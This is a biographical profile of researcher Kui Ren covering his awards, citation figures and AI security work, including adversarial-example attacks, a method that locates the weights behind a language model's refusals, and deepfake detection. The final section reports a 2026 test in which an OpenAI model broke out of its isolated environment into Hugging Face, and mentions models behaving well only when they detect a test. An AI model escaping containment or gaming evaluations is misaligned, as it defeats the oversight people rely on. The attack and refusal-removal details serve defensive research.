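Black Hat's 2024 biography of Ren lists two first prizes for natural science, one from Zhejiang province and one from the Chinese Institute of Electronics. Qin and another colleague, Zhibo Wang, also have first prizes from both bodies, so the awards probably went to a team. The School's 2025 profile dates the institute's prize to 2023. It dates the provincial prize to 2022 in its list of the School's honors but to 2023 in Qin's biography, perhaps because one is the year of the prize and the other the year of the ceremony.

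By about 2022, Ren had also received Zhejiang University's first Guohua Outstanding Scholar Award and a technical achievement award from the IEEE Communications Society's committee on information security. The university later gave him its Bole Award, named after a legendary judge of horses whose name now stands for people who recognise talent.

Several of his papers won prizes after the move, including one at the mobile computing conference MobiSys in 2020. He also has a test-of-time award from INFOCOM, the conference where his two cloud papers appeared in 2010. Such awards recognize older papers with lasting influence, so this one was for work he did before his return.

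By about 2024 Ren was vice chair of the IEEE Computer Society committee that evaluates candidates for IEEE Fellow. He also sits on China's national advisory committee on data and on Zhejiang's provincial political advisory body.

### Papers and citations

In January 2021, Zhejiang University credited Ren with over 300 papers, over 34,000 citations and an h-index of 75. By 2024, the figures were over 400 papers, over 49,000 citations and an h-index of 94. In July 2026, 科学网 reported more than 500 papers, over 61,000 citations and an h-index of 111.

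An h-index of 94 means that 94 of his papers had at least 94 citations each. That requires 8,836 citations (94 × 94), less than a fifth of his total, so much of the rest must come from papers with far more than 94. His papers averaged about 120 citations each, but a few famous papers can raise an average considerably.

These figures show that other researchers use or at least discuss his work, but they are a poor guide to whether it is correct. When researchers broke the first version of his cloud auditing scheme, their papers cited it, and those citations count as much as citations from researchers who built on it.

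The totals also don't separate Ren's recent work from his earlier work. His total has grown since his return both because of new research in Hangzhou and because people still cite his papers from Chicago and Buffalo. A researcher who stopped writing in 2018 could still have had a healthy rise in citations by 2024.

Each co-author also gets full credit for a paper, however small their part, which matters for someone who leads a large group. The 2025 profile credits Ren with over 90 patents and the whole School with over 110. Even if some of his patents date from earlier jobs, he probably shares most of them with colleagues and students, and the total doesn't show who had the ideas.

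## Research and public statements on AI security, 2020 to 2026

IEEE and ACM honored Ren for his work on wireless networks and the cloud, but by 2020 he was also studying attacks on AI models. AI security means protecting AI models and their data from attack, theft and misuse, and testing them for weaknesses. In 2024 Black Hat listed AI security among his main fields, alongside data security and the security of smart devices and vehicles.

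### Adversarial examples and the 2020 survey

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In 2020, Ren, Tianhang Zheng, Zhan Qin and Xue Liu published *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, a survey of how researchers make such inputs and defend against them, with funding from Ant Financial (now Ant Group).

Suppose a model f should give an image x the label y. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if

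D(x, x′) < η and f(x′) ≠ y,

where D measures how different the two images are and η is the largest difference allowed. D can be the number of changed pixels, the ordinary straight-line distance or the largest change to any one pixel.

One of the simplest attacks is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

J is the model's loss, a number that rises as its answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows which way to change each pixel's value to increase the loss, and the attack changes each value by ε in that direction.

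A toy model shows why tiny changes to an image can be enough to change its classification. The model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and classifies the image as a cat if the total is above zero. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.02, each in the direction that lowers the total, reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. An image that scored 1.5 then scores −0.5 and is no longer classified as a cat. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.02.

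Real models are far more complicated, and Ren and colleagues listed the cause of adversarial examples as an unresolved question. They thought the evidence pointed to high-dimensional data and too few training examples. They also described physical attacks, in which researchers had printed glasses frames that made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, and had altered traffic signs so that a classifier misread them more than 80% of the time.

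The survey sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's structure and weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can compute the gradient directly. A gray-box attacker knows only the structure, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. An attacker without the weights can train a substitute model, make adversarial examples for it, and try them on the target. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer from one model to another.

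Defenses are either heuristic, meaning they have worked in experiments, or certified, meaning they come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can raise the error rate above a certain bound. Ren and colleagues judged adversarial training the best heuristic defense. In this method, an attack algorithm searches for the most damaging permitted change to each training image, and the model learns from the altered version.

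Training against the one-step attack cut one model's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but attacks that took many small steps still fooled it. Training against multi-step attacks gave better protection. Under the strongest attack in the survey, which Zheng, Ren and a colleague had designed, one such model kept 88.56% accuracy on handwritten digits, but accuracy on small color photographs fell to 44.71%. The training also took a lot of computing power, with the winning entry in one competition needing 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

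Defenses that needed less computation blurred the image, resized it at random or otherwise made the gradient hard to compute. Of nine heuristic defenses presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, seven failed once attackers adapted to them. Another defense raised accuracy under attack from 1.5% to 27.9%, according to its creators, but other researchers measured 0.6% on a different model.

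Certified defenses avoided this problem, but their guarantees were weak. One guaranteed an error rate of at most 36.4% on small color photographs if no pixel changed by more than 2/255 of its range. These defenses also did not scale to very deep networks or large datasets.

Ren and colleagues concluded that no defense was both effective and efficient. They said this was partly because a defense should withstand every attack, while an attack needs to beat only one kind of defense. The evidence they collected supports them, and it also gives reason to distrust the higher accuracy figures for heuristic defenses under attack. Those figures reflect only the attacks researchers have tried so far, and a stronger attack can lower them.

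### AIcert

Ren led the development of AIcert, a platform for testing the security of AI systems. In July 2024, AIcert was one of eight projects to win an Excellent Case award at a conference in Xi'an, according to Zhejiang University's *AI Security Assessment Platform AIcert* (2024). The China Electronics Society (also known as the Chinese Institute of Electronics) gave the award and has given Ren a science prize too.

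The university says AIcert examines an AI system's data, models, algorithms and software frameworks, as well as the system as a whole. It rates the system on six qualities, including robustness, usability and explainability. For generative models, it checks the security of the training data and of the model itself, the content the model produces, and how the model handles questions it should refuse. The laboratory has used AIcert on 35 open-source models. The laboratory and a Chinese electronics standards institute published what the university calls the first list of security assessments for large models.

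The university describes the method only in general terms, such as automated testing and "multi-level full-stack threat perception". It does not say how many questions each model gets, who or what judges the answers, or how often the judgments are wrong. A fair test also has to count the harmless questions a model refuses, because a model can avoid producing harmful content by refusing every question.

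The outside evidence is the award and the standards institute's involvement. The society chooses projects it thinks other organisations could learn from or adopt, so the award shows that the society found AIcert promising, but not that AIcert's results are accurate. The university does not name any company or regulator that uses the platform.

Ren has also co-written research papers on testing AI models. He and eleven others wrote S-Eval, which presents a method for automatically evaluating the safety of language models and appeared in an ACM journal in 2025, according to *Kui Ren 0001*, his page in the dblp computer science bibliography. The same year he co-wrote a preprint on how well automated judges assess harmful answers. It is unclear whether AIcert uses either.

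### Which weights keep a language model safe

For 2025, dblp lists 36 journal articles and 35 conference papers by Ren, not counting those by the Columbia mathematician of the same name. Many are about AI, including work on a defense against hidden triggers that attackers plant in models and on a way to run a language model on private data.

This Ren also co-wrote two papers on defenses from 2026, both of which identify him by his affiliation with the State Key Laboratory. He is the last author of each, usually the senior researcher's position, but neither paper describes his contribution.

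Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, deal with a weakness in the way developers make language models safe. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, but later training for an unrelated task can wear the refusals away. Qi and colleagues looked for the weights that the refusals depend on, so that developers can strengthen or protect them:

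1. They send the model harmful requests. A second model, the judge, estimates the probability that each answer is safe, and the average of these estimates is the safety score S.
2. They calculate how much S would change if each weight changed slightly. Ordinary text gets in the way because the model either picks a word or doesn't, with nothing in between. They therefore replace each word with a weighted blend of possible words, which changes smoothly.
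3. They multiply this sensitivity by σ, an estimate of how much the weight is likely to vary. The result is the weight's expected safety impact, ESI = |σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ|, where θᵢ is the weight.

For example, a weight with a sensitivity of 10 and a σ of 0.001 scores 0.01, while one with a sensitivity of 2 and a σ of 0.02 scores 0.04. The second ranks higher because it is likely to move much further. σ presumably describes the group of weights that a weight belongs to, since a single weight in one copy of a model has no spread.

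To check the ranking, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top 1% of weights in an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. Its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. The rate was 15.6% with noise on a random 1% of the weights, and 37.6% with the best earlier ranking method. This is good evidence that the ranking finds weights that matter for refusals.

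Many of these weights were in the middle layers of ordinary models, but in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word, they were mostly in the late layers.

Qi and colleagues used the ranking in two ways. For models without safety training, they trained only the top 1% of weights, for 100 rounds, on examples of safe answers. On WildJailbreak, a harder set of requests, this cut a Llama 3 model's rate of harmful answers from 62.5% to 19.1%, compared with 37.4% for the best alternative. With other training data, the rate on HarmBench fell from 41.2% to either 5.2% or 9.1%; they report both figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

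For models that were already safe, they did the reverse. They froze the important weights and trained only the 10% with the lowest scores on a new task:

| Llama 3 after training to classify news | Correct on the task | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.0% | 15.0% | 30.5% |
| Random 10% of weights | 89.8% | 25.4% | 46.8% |
| Lowest-scoring 10% | 90.5% | 15.8% | 32.4% |

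The model learned the task just as well and lost little of its safety. Qi and colleagues put the loss at no more than 1%, which is slightly too low. Across three models and three tasks, harmful answers rose by up to 1.1 percentage points on HarmBench and 2.0 on WildJailbreak.

Freezing the weights prevents developers from damaging the safeguards by accident, but it does not stop someone who has the weights from removing the safeguards deliberately. Outsiders also cannot apply the method to closed commercial models, because it requires access to the weights.

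### Detecting generated images

The State Key Laboratory also launched DFscan, a platform for detecting faked images and video, because existing detectors were often inaccurate and performed poorly on new kinds of forgery, according to Zhejiang University's *Achievements Released by the State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security*.

In *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the second problem. Many detectors start from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which developers then train further on real and fake images. CLIP's original training taught it to recognize what an image shows, such as whose face it is. Shuai and colleagues argue that when the traces of forgery are faint, the detector relies on this knowledge instead, which doesn't help it spot fakes.

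They measured how much more similar CLIP's internal representations were for two images of the same person than for images of different people. If the further training had shifted these representations toward signs of forgery, this gap should have shrunk. It fell only from 0.333 to 0.317 on the dataset used for training, and it rose on two datasets not used for training, from 0.385 to 0.398 and from 0.392 to 0.413.

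These figures do not prove that the gap does harm, because a detector could respond to faces and still identify fakes. In two further checks, Shuai and colleagues found that the detector was more likely to misclassify images whose descriptions depended more on content, and that weakening the content part improved a simple detector's results on unfamiliar images.

To fix this, they subtract the content. An unmodified copy of CLIP processes the same images, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the main directions in which its descriptions vary. If f is the detector's description of an image and Pf is the part of it along those directions, the corrected description is roughly f − λPf. Suppose the content part has size 3 and the forgery part 0.2. With λ at 0.9, the content part shrinks to 0.3, close to the size of the forgery part. Subtracting too much can also remove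 useful evidence, so the method adjusts λ for each image and layer.

EFFORT, an earlier detector, uses the same decomposition but keeps the main directions, on the theory that knowledge of content helps. Removing them worked better in the tests. Across 38 datasets, Shuai and colleagues raised accuracy on generated images from 93.6% to 96.3%, which removes about two fifths of the errors. For faked faces in video, they raised the AUC from 93.4% to 96.3%. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real video.

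Even 96.3% accuracy leaves many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are fake and the detector is equally accurate on real and fake ones. It catches about 96 fakes but also flags about 366 real images, so nearly four out of five alarms are false. A website could use such a detector to choose images for a person to check, but it should not delete flagged images automatically.

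### What Ren has said in public

Ren's known public remarks on AI are few and mostly concern data. In the abstract for his 2024 IEEE ICCC talk, "Data Security: Challenges and Progresses", he connected the value of data to the growth of AI and large language models. He said the ability to develop and use data had become an essential indicator of how competitive companies and countries are. He also warned of leaks, damage to data and breaches of privacy, and listed language model security among the areas of research that address these risks.

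On 12 June 2024 he was invited to speak at a lecture organised by China's National Data Bureau, according to Zhejiang University's *Professor Ren Kui, Executive Deputy Director of the State Key Laboratory* (2024). The subject was privacy computing, which includes techniques such as secure multi-party computation. The bureau's director, Liu Liehong, called at the event for data to be "usable but invisible", according to AntTech's *Privacy Computing Technology Theory and Practice*.

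In July 2025 Ren was last author of a preprint titled "Rethinking Data Protection in the (Generative) Artificial Intelligence Era". It has ten other authors, so its arguments are not his alone. He has no known speeches or interviews on AI risk from 2025 or 2026.

### Systems with unintended goals

Most of this research deals with people who attack or misuse AI, or with safeguards that fail by accident. An AI system may also pursue goals that nobody intended, without any attacker. *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (钟, 2026) describes a July 2026 security test in which an OpenAI model broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for data related to the test. Ren has made no known public statement on this risk.

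His work relates to it mainly through the safety ranking by Qi and colleagues. In principle, their method could find the weights behind any behavior that a judge can score. But HarmBench and WildJailbreak test whether a model complies with harmful requests, and nobody asked the OpenAI model to break into Hugging Face. To study unrequested behavior like this, researchers would need situations that trigger it and a judge that can recognize it. Even then, they could miss it in a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test.
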